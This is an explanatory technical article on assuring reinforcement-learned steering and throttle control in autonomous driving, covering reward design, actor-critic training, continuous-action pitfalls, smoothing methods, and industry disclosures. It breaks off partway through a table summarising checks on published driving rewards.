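# Safety of reinforcement learning in autonomous driving: assuring learned steering and throttle control

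## How a learned driving policy produces steering and throttle

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with better scores become more likely. In autonomous driving, the program is usually a neural network that takes in what the car observes and outputs what the car should do. Engineers call this network the policy. Most of the training takes place in a simulator because an untrained policy crashes often.

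Many driving policies output continuous actions, such as a steering angle or an acceleration, which can take any value in a range. These are hard to check. A safety engineer can check a lift controller's commands one at a time, but there are too many possible steering angles to do the same for a car. A slightly wrong angle also puts the car in a position where the next decision is harder. Other problems, such as a camera missing a pedestrian, would affect any learned driving policy, whatever the form of its output.

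Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Its main product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. A policy that works on a dry motorway in daylight may be useless on an icy lane, so a safety case means little unless it specifies this domain.

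### One turn of the driving loop

Suppose a car is following a lorry into a left-hand bend. The state, $s_t$, includes the car's position, speed and heading, the lorry thirty metres ahead with its brake lights on, and the shape of the road. The policy receives what the sensors detect of that state and outputs an action, $a_t$, perhaps slight left steering and light braking. A fraction of a second later, in the new state, $s_{t+1}$, the gap is twenty-eight metres and the car is slightly further into the bend. The simulator then computes a reward, $r_t$, and the policy acts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the policy observes next.

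*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the L3 team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, contains a complete example of a driving reward:

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{H}\prod_{k} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The term $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, and $d_t$ equals 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise. The term $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, rate safety, rule compliance and comfort. They are multiplied together, so a zero on any one of them makes the driving credit for that step zero. $H$ is the number of steps in a run, here 110.

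Training aims at more than the next reward. It maximises the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The Xiaomi team set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 and ran the policy five times a second. A reward ten seconds, or fifty steps, away therefore carries about 60 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. This is enough to make early braking worthwhile, even though it reduces immediate progress.

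### Training an actor and a critic

The return is known only after the commands that led to it, and it does not show which command caused a failure. If the car leaves the road at second twelve, the fault may lie in a steering command at second nine. Most methods for continuous action deal with this by training two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given state. Developers train the critic to make its estimate for the present state match the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next state.

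Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, uses the critic in the most direct way. The actor $\mu_\theta$ maps a state to one definite action, and the critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training pulls the critic towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'\big(s_{t+1}, \mu'(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where the primes mark slow-moving copies of both networks that keep the target from jumping about. Since the critic is a smooth function of the action, one can compute whether a slightly larger steering angle would raise its estimate or lower it. DDPG then shifts the actor's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises it:

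$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\big].$$

The algorithm adds random noise to the actor's actions during training so that it tries actions the actor would not otherwise choose. It also stores and reuses old experience, which saves simulator time. Its weakness is that training shifts the actor toward actions the critic rates highly, even when the critic's estimate is wrong.

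Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is more cautious. Its actor puts out a probability distribution over actions, for instance a bell-shaped curve over steering angles, and training samples from it. After a stretch of driving the algorithm computes an advantage $A_t$ for each sampled action, which measures how much better things went than the critic had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. The caution lies in a limit on each update. With $\rho_t$ as the new probability of the sampled action divided by the old one, PPO maximises

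$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

so that once an action's probability has moved by more than a small fraction $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing it further. The limit applies to the training update. It places no bound on what the finished policy may do with the steering wheel.

PPO trains on driving data collected with the current policy and discards the data after a few passes, so it needs a great deal of simulation. The Xiaomi team ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors and finished training in about 21 hours. This was possible because their simulator tracks objects on a map and doesn't render camera images.

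### Copying human drivers

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, in which developers train the network to reproduce recorded human driving, without a reward or a simulator. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) traces the idea back to ALVINN and NVIDIA's later DAVE-2, each of which used a single network to output control commands directly. Those early systems struggled with rare situations and with surroundings unlike their training data.

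Part of the problem is that human drivers rarely make the mistakes a network would need to see to learn how to recover. If the network drifts half a metre to the right, it has few recorded examples of cars in that position, so its next output is less reliable. The drift then grows, and the car moves still further from anything in the data. Xu and colleagues call this mismatch by its standard name, covariate shift. They list two other limits of imitation, which are that it depends on expensive and sometimes poor demonstrations and that critical events are scarce in ordinary driving.

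During reinforcement learning, the policy's own errors take the car into those off-centre states, so the policy trains on them. But this training depends on a simulator and a reward, either of which can be wrong in ways that a recording of a real driver on a real road is not. Developers often start with imitation and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

### From a list of manoeuvres to the pedals

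The kind of output a policy produces matters as much for safety as how it learned. At the coarsest level, the policy picks a manoeuvre from a list. One of NVIDIA's driving models, for example, outputs "meta-actions" such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping. A person can examine every manoeuvre on such a list, but other software still has to work out the path and speed.

At a finer level, the policy outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path with speeds, typically given as a series of points covering the next few seconds. A separate tracking controller turns the trajectory into commands. A simple controller steers towards a point on the path some metres ahead and sets throttle or brake according to the difference between the planned and actual speeds. With low-level control, the network commands steering, throttle and brake itself, without an intermediate plan. Software can compare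 a planned path with the map and surrounding traffic before the car follows it, but it needs a model of the vehicle to predict where a steering command will lead.

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes both trajectory output and low-level control in one system. The Qualcomm AI Research group began with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs a driving plan. They trained it by imitation on about 3.1 million samples. For each image, it predicts one series of points along a path and another that implies a speed.

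Reinforcement learning then adds a small policy that corrects this plan, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen. The system reads the planned path at four fixed distances ahead of the car, which yields four sideways offsets $\hat y^1,\dots,\hat y^4$, and computes a planned speed $\hat v$. The added policy takes in these five numbers along with the large model's internal features and puts out five corrections, and the system sums and limits them:

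$$y^i = \mathrm{clip}(\hat y^i + \Delta y^i), \qquad v = \mathrm{clip}(\hat v + \Delta v).$$

The policy learns continuous actions through PPO, but none of them is a pedal command. A fixed controller converts them into a steering value and a single number between −1 and 1 that represents either brake or throttle. The reward multiplies progress along the route by penalty factors between 0 and 1 and subtracts a large penalty for events such as a collision or running a red light, which also end the run.

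Shi and colleagues treat the controller as part of the simulated environment. PPO needs only the probability of the sampled correction and the reward that followed, so no gradient has to pass through the controller. The policy therefore learns to drive with that particular controller, a consequence the paper does not pursue. Fitting a different controller in the car would put the policy in a different environment from the one it was trained in.

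They tested the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 36 routes of one to two kilometres with hazards. Each model received a driving score that combined distance covered with penalties for infractions. The imitation-trained model scored 18.43 and completed no route successfully. After reinforcement learning, its score rose to 39.89 and its success rate to 25 per cent. A version that output steering, throttle and brake commands directly instead of waypoints, and was trained in the same way, scored 33.91 and had a success rate of 19.44 per cent.

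That gap is weak evidence, because on 36 routes those success rates amount to nine successful routes against seven. Shi and colleagues also suggest, plausibly, that the direct version did worse because it discarded the waypoints that the large model had already learned to predict. If so, the experiment compares a policy that starts from a working plan with one that has to learn to produce control outputs from scratch. It doesn't show how low-level control would compare if both started from scratch.

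The amount of training mattered more than the form of the output. With 10 million samples and small batches, the waypoint version scored 12.72, worse than the imitation-trained model it was supposed to improve. The full run used 100 million samples from 64 copies of CARLA and took about six days. CLEAR has driven only in simulation, and transfer to real roads remains future work.

### A teacher that steers and a student that plans

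*DriveZero* divides the job between two networks. The first, DriveRL, is a small teacher with 5.7 million parameters. It receives exact information that a real car would not have: the positions and recent motion of up to 96 road users, pieces of the map, the traffic lights and two goal points. It starts from random weights and learns by PPO alone. Recordings of real traffic supply the starting scenes and the goals, but the teacher never trains to copy the human driver.

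The actor network outputs longitudinal jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the rate at which the steering angle changes. This is very nearly low-level control, with no planned path between the network and the vehicle, though a real car still needs something to convert the resulting acceleration into throttle and brake. Jerk is limited to between −8 and 5 m/s³, and the steering rate to 0.8 radians per second in either direction. At five decisions a second, one action can turn the front wheels by at most 0.16 radians, or about nine degrees. Within those limits, the actor outputs a single-peaked probability distribution for each quantity. The system samples from these distributions in training and uses their peaks in testing.

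On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the teacher averaged 93.01 out of 100 over six closed-loop tests and outscored a replay of the human's own drive in all of them. The replay loses points in the three reactive tests because the surrounding cars respond to the test vehicle but the replay cannot respond to them. The non-reactive tests are a fairer comparison, and the teacher's margins there were smaller. It scored 95.16 against the replay's 93.53 on the largest set of scenes, and 94.50 against 94.03 on a random selection.

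The critic can also help choose actions after training. At each decision, the system can sample up to 64 alternative actions and score each by simulating it for five steps and adding the critic's estimate of later reward. It replaces the policy's first choice only if an alternative scores higher by a set margin. This raised the average to 93.57.

The second network, the student, takes four camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and produces 64 candidate paths of 20 points each. A scoring component picks one. For every recorded frame, the researchers ran the frozen teacher forward from that moment and trained the student to match the path the teacher drove. The student was never run in a simulator during training. Because it imitates a driver, though one trained by reinforcement learning instead of a human, it could in principle have the same problem of drifting away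 from the training data as earlier imitation learners.

In a controlled comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths, students that copied human drivers scored 93.92 and students that copied the reinforcement-learning teacher scored 93.61. Copying the teacher gave a higher score, 94.41, only when the researchers gave it different goals in the same scene and so obtained several valid paths where the recording held one. On this evidence, the teacher's paths are no better to copy than a human's, but the teacher is useful because it can generate paths that nobody drove.

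*TerraTransfer++* (2026) relies even less on recorded driving. Its teacher policy learns by self-play, controlling many vehicles that share the road. The simulator takes road layouts from nuPlan's maps and generates starting positions and goals itself, using no recorded trajectories or human actions. The researchers then distil the teacher's driving into a second teacher that also plans trajectories, and align a vision-based student with either teacher.

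The Xiaomi team reports that the teacher, DriveRL, is the part of DriveZero that has driven on public roads. DriveRL is a reinforcement-learned policy that commands jerk and steering rate. The team says it trained the policy on its own recordings with self-play, then deployed it on a small fleet, where it controlled a vehicle in dense urban traffic. Onboard detection, mapping and navigation software supplied the information that the simulator had provided in training. The team provides a demonstration video but does not report the distance driven, the number of interventions or whether a safety driver was at the wheel, so the trial offers little evidence for a safety case.

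### What the companies disclose about production systems

Companies whose cars already carry customers rarely explain both how they used reinforcement learning in training and what form the driving policy's output takes.

Momenta, a Chinese supplier of assisted-driving software, makes the strongest claims for reinforcement learning. In a March notice, Momenta (2026) described its R6 model as the first reinforcement-learning model in China to reach mass production on an end-to-end architecture, which learns the whole step from sensor data to driving output. It said that R6 was trained on more than 100 million samples selected from over 8 billion kilometres of driving, and would enter production in Toyota models such as the bZ5 during the year. In April, Momenta (2026) announced that a successor, R7, had entered mass production. The company says it trains R7 on tens of millions of simulated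 situations inside a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. Momenta also counts more than 800,000 vehicles with its system, but that figure covers all its products, not just R7. In neither notice does Momenta specify the reward or whether the models output a trajectory or low-level commands. It also gives no data to support its claim that R6 could substantially surpass human drivers in safety.

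Waymo operates driverless taxis. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a driving system that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. The company rejects designs that go straight from raw pixels to steering commands, on the ground that it is hard to see how they reach a decision. The document mentions reinforcement learning as one of the techniques in the checking layer, and again as something that closed-loop simulation makes possible. Neither passage establishes whether reinforcement learning was used to train the policy that proposes the trajectories.

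Tesla describes the network behind its supervised driver-assistance software as end-to-end. This label does not establish whether the network outputs steering and throttle directly or whether it was trained with reinforcement learning. CLEAR and DriveZero's student are both end-to-end systems, but they output planned paths. An end-to-end network can also learn from human driving alone, from rewards, or from a mixture.

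NVIDIA documents both points for Alpamayo 2 Super, a model it offers to carmakers for commercial use. According to a technical post by NVIDIA, a 32-billion-parameter component interprets video from up to seven cameras, and a 2-billion-parameter component turns the first component's internal representation into a future trajectory. The company says it used reinforcement learning after the main training. The model runs in data centres. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* classed the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", from which developers can distil smaller networks for the car. The effect of the reinforcement learning on a customer's car therefore depends on how well the smaller network copies the larger one, much as with DriveZero's student.

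That division has begun to shift. In October NVIDIA announced another model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, and said that Volvo Cars and the ride-hailing company Bolt would adopt its Alpamayo software for future vehicles. In November it published *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), a post about running such models with the computing power and response times available in a car. The Swedish truck company Einride is moving more slowly. According to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*, it will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", comparing the model's decisions with those of its existing software and its human driver without letting the model control the truck. Einride plans a live road evaluation for the second half of 2027.

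## What changes when the action is a number rather than a choice from a list

A policy that chooses from five manoeuvres gives each a score, and the software selects the manoeuvre with the highest. If the policy instead outputs a steering value, that number goes through several conversions before the tyres respond.

### From the network's output to the tyre

Most continuous policies, like PPO's actor, output a bell-shaped distribution over actions, called a Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training action starts as a sample from it:

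$$u = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1).$$

A steering command sampled from a Gaussian can exceed the range through which the front wheels can turn. Some developers clip the sample, replacing any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, the mean 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, clipping sets about 37 per cent of samples to exactly full lock. Others squash the sample $u$ with $a = \tanh(u)$, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. This curve is almost flat near its ends. At $u = 3$ the action is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, so the training signal that could bring the steering back from the limit is very weak.

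The software then scales the result to physical units:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_{\max}+\delta_{\min}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min})\,a.$$

The scaling of the network's output to a physical command is part of the driving behaviour. If the DriveZero teacher's jerk range of −8 to 5 m/s³ were scaled linearly, an output of zero would mean −1.5 m/s³, and the car would ease into braking. Making the range symmetrical later would therefore change how the car drives, even with the same network.

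Fixed limits also have different effects at different speeds. The same teacher can turn the front wheels by up to 0.16 radians in one decision. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase that starts with its wheels straight, simple geometry gives a sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s² at 5 m/s, which is mild. At 15 m/s, an ordinary urban speed, it gives 12.9 m/s². Dry tyres can usually supply only about 9 m/s², so the car would slide.

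After scaling, the computer and the vehicle's data network delay the command, a motor turns the steering, and the tyres take a moment to build up sideways force. For braking, as BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* explains, the driving system sends an electronic command, the braking system works out how much force to apply, and the anti-lock, traction and stability systems act to prevent a skid. The car therefore responds to the policy's number after a delay and may not carry it out exactly. If the simulator carried out every command instantly, the policy learned to control a car that responds differently from the real one.

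### The policy that explored and the policy that drives

The random component that helped the policy explore has no use on the road, so developers normally remove it. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (Liang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the deterministic output as the typical choice for deployment and evaluation. For a Gaussian policy, this output is the mean. DDPG also needs added randomness in training but not on the road, because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out, a deterministic policy does not explore by itself.

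The deployed controller will usually drive better than it did in training because it no longer adds random noise to its steering and throttle commands. Collision rates from the training logs were measured with that noise, so engineers have to test the deployed controller separately.

Squashing makes even "the mean action" ambiguous. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. Squashing the mean gives 0.76, the action the deployed policy would output. Averaging the squashed samples gives 0.55, the car's average action in training. The difference shrinks as $\sigma$ shrinks, and a well-trained policy often has a small $\sigma$, but this isn't guaranteed.

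The problem is worse when two quite different actions are both good. Suppose a box lies in the lane and the car can pass it on either side. A Gaussian has one peak, so a policy that has not settled on a side may centre its distribution between them, and some of its samples will miss the box to the left and some to the right. Without the noise, the car would drive into the box. A policy choosing from "left", "right" and "straight on" would take whichever option scored highest, rather than a midpoint between two options.

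### Half a degree of steering

The kinematic bicycle model is the simplest useful description of a turning car. It merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tyres roll without slipping sideways. With speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and a small constant steering error $\delta$ at the road wheels, the error in heading after time $t$ is about $v\delta t/L$. The car then travels along that wrong heading, and the sideways offset is

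$$y(t) \approx \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}.$$

The sideways distance a steering error causes in a given time grows with the square of speed, because a faster car both changes heading more quickly and travels further in the wrong direction. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, an error of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) causes a sideways movement of 0.16 metres in one second at 10 m/s and 1.4 metres at 30 m/s. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so at the higher speed it would reach the lane line in about 0.8 seconds.

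The figure for 30 m/s is probably too high, because front tyres slip at motorway speeds and most production cars turn less than this model predicts.

The calculation also assumes that nothing reacts for a second. In closed loop, the policy observes the drift and steers back. Suppose the correction takes effect 0.4 seconds after the error begins, which allows for the interval between decisions and the delay in the steering. By then the car is 0.22 metres off its line and moving sideways at 1.1 m/s. Steering half a degree the other way takes another 0.4 seconds to stop that movement, and by then the car is 0.45 metres off its line. A stronger correction would stop it sooner, but if it is based on late information it can overshoot and make the car weave.

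Feedback corrects temporary errors better than permanent ones. Suppose hitting a kerb has knocked the wheels half a degree out of alignment. If the policy steers back by one degree for every metre of offset and has no memory of past offsets, the car settles half a metre from the centre of the lane, where the correction cancels the fault. Removing this offset requires a controller that accumulates the error over time, or a policy whose inputs include enough history to do the same.

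The policy can correct only the errors it observes. If a badly calibrated camera puts the centre of the lane half a metre too far left, the policy will steadily hold the wrong line. When the policy itself causes a steering error, recovery depends on whether its next output, from a slightly unfamiliar position, is better.

### Why policies end up at the limits

Reinforcement learning often produces policies that use the ends of their range and little in between. Control engineers call this bang-bang control, and it is not always a training fault. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show why by considering a system whose motion depends linearly on the action, $\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1. The reward is $r(s)$ minus a cost $c(a)$ for using the controls. By a standard result in optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle,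 the best action at each instant maximises

$$p^{\top} g(s)\,a - c(a),$$

where $p$ measures how much a small change in the present state would add to the reward still to come. If using the controls costs nothing, this expression is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. The best action is then full left or full right, full throttle or full brake, except where the line happens to be level. A cost of $a^2$ changes the answer to $\tfrac{1}{2}p^{\top}g(s)$, a moderate value, until that too reaches a limit. A cost proportional to $|a|$ gives full one way, full the other way, or nothing.

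To test how far this carries over to learned policies, Seyde and colleagues took four algorithms, including PPO, and replaced the Gaussian with a distribution that could select only the two extremes of each action. They trained both kinds of policy on simulated tasks such as running on four legs and swinging up a pole on a cart. The extremes-only policies generally matched the Gaussian ones. Many of the trained Gaussian policies also output mostly extreme values, though they could output anything in the range. The cart-and-pole policy, however, used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced. The reward for that task did include a penalty for action.

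Seyde and colleagues also tested stuck and dropped sensor readings, sensor noise, slower control and a delay of six steps, and the two kinds of policy held up about equally well. They suggest that the simulated bodies smoothed out the jumps, since a heavy limb cannot follow a rapidly switching motor. None of the tasks involved driving. A car's mass will similarly smooth the effect of a switching command on its path, but passengers will still feel the switching, and it will still put load on the brakes and steering motor.

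In the same experiments, penalizing the policy for large or sudden actions reduced the switching, but it made the policies only slightly more robust to disturbances and sometimes lowered their performance on the original task. Where rewards were rare, the penalty could prevent learning altogether, because the Gaussian policies kept their actions small to reduce the penalty and never found the reward.

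Saturation, when a command is stuck at its limit, also weakens feedback. Once the command is at full brake, a larger error does not increase the braking.

### Oscillation and sensitivity to small changes

A car can weave without ever reaching the limits of its steering. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this weaving in about the simplest setting possible. The policy observes the distance from a point to its target, and the point moves by exactly the amount the policy outputs, so the perfect policy outputs the distance it observes. The trained policies instead learned something close to on-off control and oscillated around the target, even though the setting had no noise or complicated physics.

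The standard measure of this kind of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert \le K\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs $s$ and $s'$. It limits how much the action can change for a given change in the input. Suppose a policy's steering changes by ten degrees for each metre of measured offset in the lane. A measurement error of five centimetres then moves the wheels by half a degree, which is the error in the bicycle example. A low $K$ rules this out. But one low limit everywhere could also rule out a proper response to a child stepping off the pavement, where a small change in the camera image ought to produce a large change in braking. For this reason some methods limit the constant locally, around the states a policy actually meets.

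Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, adds two penalties to the training objective $J$:

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert.$$

The $\lambda_T$ term penalises changes in action from one step to the next. The $\lambda_S$ term penalises the difference between the action for the present state and the action for $\bar{s}_t$, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. On four simulated tasks with four algorithms, CAPS made the control signal smoother in all sixteen combinations. Average reward fell in nine and rose in seven.

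The researchers then trained controllers in simulation and flew them on a real quadrotor drone. They compared these controllers with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to get smooth flight through an elaborate reward, and with a conventional PID controller, which acts on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

| Controller, in real flight | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Roughness of control signal (×10³) |
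|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Step-to-step penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Similar-state penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by almost 80 per cent compared with Neuroflight, and all ten CAPS controllers could fly, whereas the earlier method had produced only a handful of usable ones. However, the CAPS drones followed the pilot's commands with nearly twice the error, and the traditional PID controller followed them best while staying fairly smooth. This was acceptable for a drone, but in a car, a smooth controller that responds late or imprecisely can be more dangerous than a less smooth one that follows commands accurately.

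In the simulator, using the similar-state penalty alone gave the same average roughness as the full method, but in flight the penalty alone gave a signal more than twice as rough as the full method's.

Adding a smoothing filter after a trained policy, instead of changing the policy itself, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on their toy problem, some filters caused overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how its target responds to commands, and the filter changed that response. The same risk arises if a supplier fits a slower steering motor to a car after training.

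### Smoothing in driving experiments

*Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) adapted CAPS to a model racing car, where plausible neighbouring states are harder to generate than they were for the drone. Adding noise to the drone's measured rotation rate is enough to produce one, but adding noise to the pixels of a camera image doesn't show the road from five centimetres to the left.

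Later methods mostly follow one of two approaches, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). Some, such as LipsNet and its successor LipsNet++, build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. Others, such as CAPS and L2C2, add a penalty to the training loss.

Liang and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own in the CARLA driving simulator. Their policy chooses an action and holds it for three steps. They train the critic to evaluate three steps at a time, so that its estimates match what the car will actually do, and they penalise changes between successive actions. In one task, the car had to overtake two slow vehicles in a narrow lane. The new method succeeded every time, LipsNet++ succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and the other four methods, including L2C2 and an unsmoothed baseline,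 never succeeded.

Better training seems to account for a good part of this result, and the smoother steering seems to be partly a consequence of it. Changing only the critic, without holding any action, raised the success rate from zero to 65 per cent. Holding actions without the other changes gave 50 per cent. Policies trained with L2C2, a method meant to make them smoother, steered no more smoothly than the baseline here.

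The emergency-braking task isolates comfort better, because every method stopped for the pedestrian from an approach speed of 60 km/h. Typical jerk during braking fell from 97.5 for the baseline to 47.9, and the average time to collision rose slightly, from 1.71 to 1.79 seconds, so the gentler braking did not reduce the safety margin. If jerk is in m/s³, the usual unit, even the lower figure is far outside the range that DriveZero permits its teacher, so the relative reduction is more informative than the absolute values.

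Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a car holding an action cannot respond to a sudden change until the hold ends. Too much smoothing can harm a policy in other fields too. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, a strong CAPS penalty gave slightly less jerk than the paper's own method but cut the success rate to 73.3 per cent.

### Injuries without a collision

Smooth control matters for safety as well as comfort, a 2026 TechCrunch investigation covered in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* suggests. TechCrunch obtained injury records that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and searched them for test drivers who worked on Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, reports 16 injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at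 Zoox. It says the injuries, which included sprains, back pain and whiplash, came from abrupt braking or turning in normal driving, not from collisions.

BGR reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. According to Engadget, sudden braking was the most common cause of injuries, and their true number is uncertain because the agency's reporting rules are narrow. Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its fleet had driven.

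Sudden braking can also harm people outside the car. According to 凤凰网, US regulators opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Zoox test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind.

None of these accounts attributes the braking to reinforcement learning, and they point mainly to other causes. Some Zoox cars braked for debris that wasn't there, which is a perception error. Others stopped because the autonomous system had shut itself down, so no policy was controlling the car. Waymo describes a system that proposes trajectories. The injuries still show that a hard braking command can injure people, whatever produced it. A test that counts only collisions would have found no failures in any of these drives.

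### How much of this is peculiar to continuous action

Using a number instead of a list changes less than one might expect, and abrupt switching is worse with a list. A road-wheel angle of half a degree follows a bend with a radius of about 320 metres. If the policy can choose only whole degrees, it has to alternate between zero and one to follow that bend. At 30 m/s, the bicycle model gives a sideways acceleration of zero at zero degrees and 5.6 m/s² at one degree. A list is the extreme case by the Lipschitz measure, because at the boundary between two choices the smallest change in input makes the output jump.

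A finer list fixes this but quickly grows long. Steps of a tenth of a degree between −30 and 30 give 601 steering angles, and with 100 levels of braking there are 60,100 combinations. At some point an engineer can no longer inspect each entry, and a runtime check has to correct a number instead of removing an option. Saturation can also occur when actions come from a list, as Seyde and colleagues' extremes-only policies show. Two problems do seem specific to continuous actions. A policy can average two good actions into a bad one, and errors in the critic can lead an algorithm such as DDPG, in small steps, to an action that nobody would have put on a list.

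The difference between steering commands and planned paths matters more. An error in the steering angle produces an offset that grows with the square of time. DriveZero's teacher commands the steering rate instead, which prevents sudden jumps in the wheel angle, but a constant rate error $\epsilon$ produces an offset of about $v^2\epsilon t^3/(6L)$. With an error of half a degree per second at 30 m/s, the car is 0.47 metres off after one second and 3.7 metres off after two. If a planned path lies 0.3 metres too far left, the car's offset stays at 0.3 metres, provided the tracking controller follows the path accurately.

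But the tracking controller can pass jumps in the plan on to the steering. If each new plan lies 0.3 metres to one side of the last, a controller that aims at a point ten metres ahead changes the steering by about one degree, twice the error in the bicycle example. Aiming thirty metres ahead reduces the change to a tenth of a degree, but the car then cuts corners. Predicting several steps at once does not guarantee smooth steering either. Liang and colleagues note that policies which output short sequences of commands tend to jump where one sequence ends and the next begins, and in their overtaking task a policy of this kind had the roughest steering.

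Developers have to choose that look-ahead distance and the controller's other settings. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024), they conventionally do this by tuning in simulation and on test sites, which is slow and adapts poorly to new conditions. A developer who moves from pedal commands to planned paths still has to do this tuning, and to repeat it when the tyres, the load or the vehicle changes.

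## What the reward and the training constraints fail to specify

A policy can steer smoothly and accurately and still drive dangerously if dangerous driving earns more reward. The reward has to put progress, collisions, comfort and traffic rules on one numerical scale, and how the developer weights them determines how much risk the policy will take to save time. The same problem can arise whatever form the policy's actions take, including when it picks manoeuvres from a list.

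### What a collision costs

A typical driving reward adds four terms:

$$r_t = w_p\,\Delta d_t - w_c\,c_t - w_j\,|j_t| - w_l\,l_t$$

Here $\Delta d_t$ is the distance travelled along the route in one step, $c_t$ is 1 if the car hits something, $j_t$ is the jerk, and $l_t$ is 1 if the car breaks a traffic rule. The developer chooses the weights $w$.

Suppose a metre of progress earns 1 point and a collision loses 1,000. In a training run of fixed length, a car that could have continued at 10 m/s gives up 50 points if it stops for five seconds to let a cyclist cross. Continuing therefore scores better on average whenever it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of a collision. These weights imply that saving five seconds is worth a one-in-twenty risk of hitting a cyclist, which no developer would write down as a rule. Lowering the acceptable risk to one in a million would take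 a penalty of 50 million points. A collision usually ends the run as well, so the policy also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. If that is another 500 points, the acceptable risk with the original penalty falls only to 3.3 per cent.

To keep the ride comfortable, the reward also deducts 0.1 points per m/s³ of jerk in each step. An emergency stop with a jerk of 10 m/s³ over five steps therefore loses 5 points, so braking that hard raises the expected reward only if it cuts the risk of collision by more than half a percentage point.

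CLEAR and DriveZero multiply some of their scores instead of adding them, but both still subtract a separate penalty for a collision. The size of that penalty determines how much driving credit would offset a collision.

### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the trade-offs implied by rewards that researchers had used. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and chose ten for close study, writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They then applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward has a fault, and failing any of the other four suggests there may be one.

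| Check | What it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
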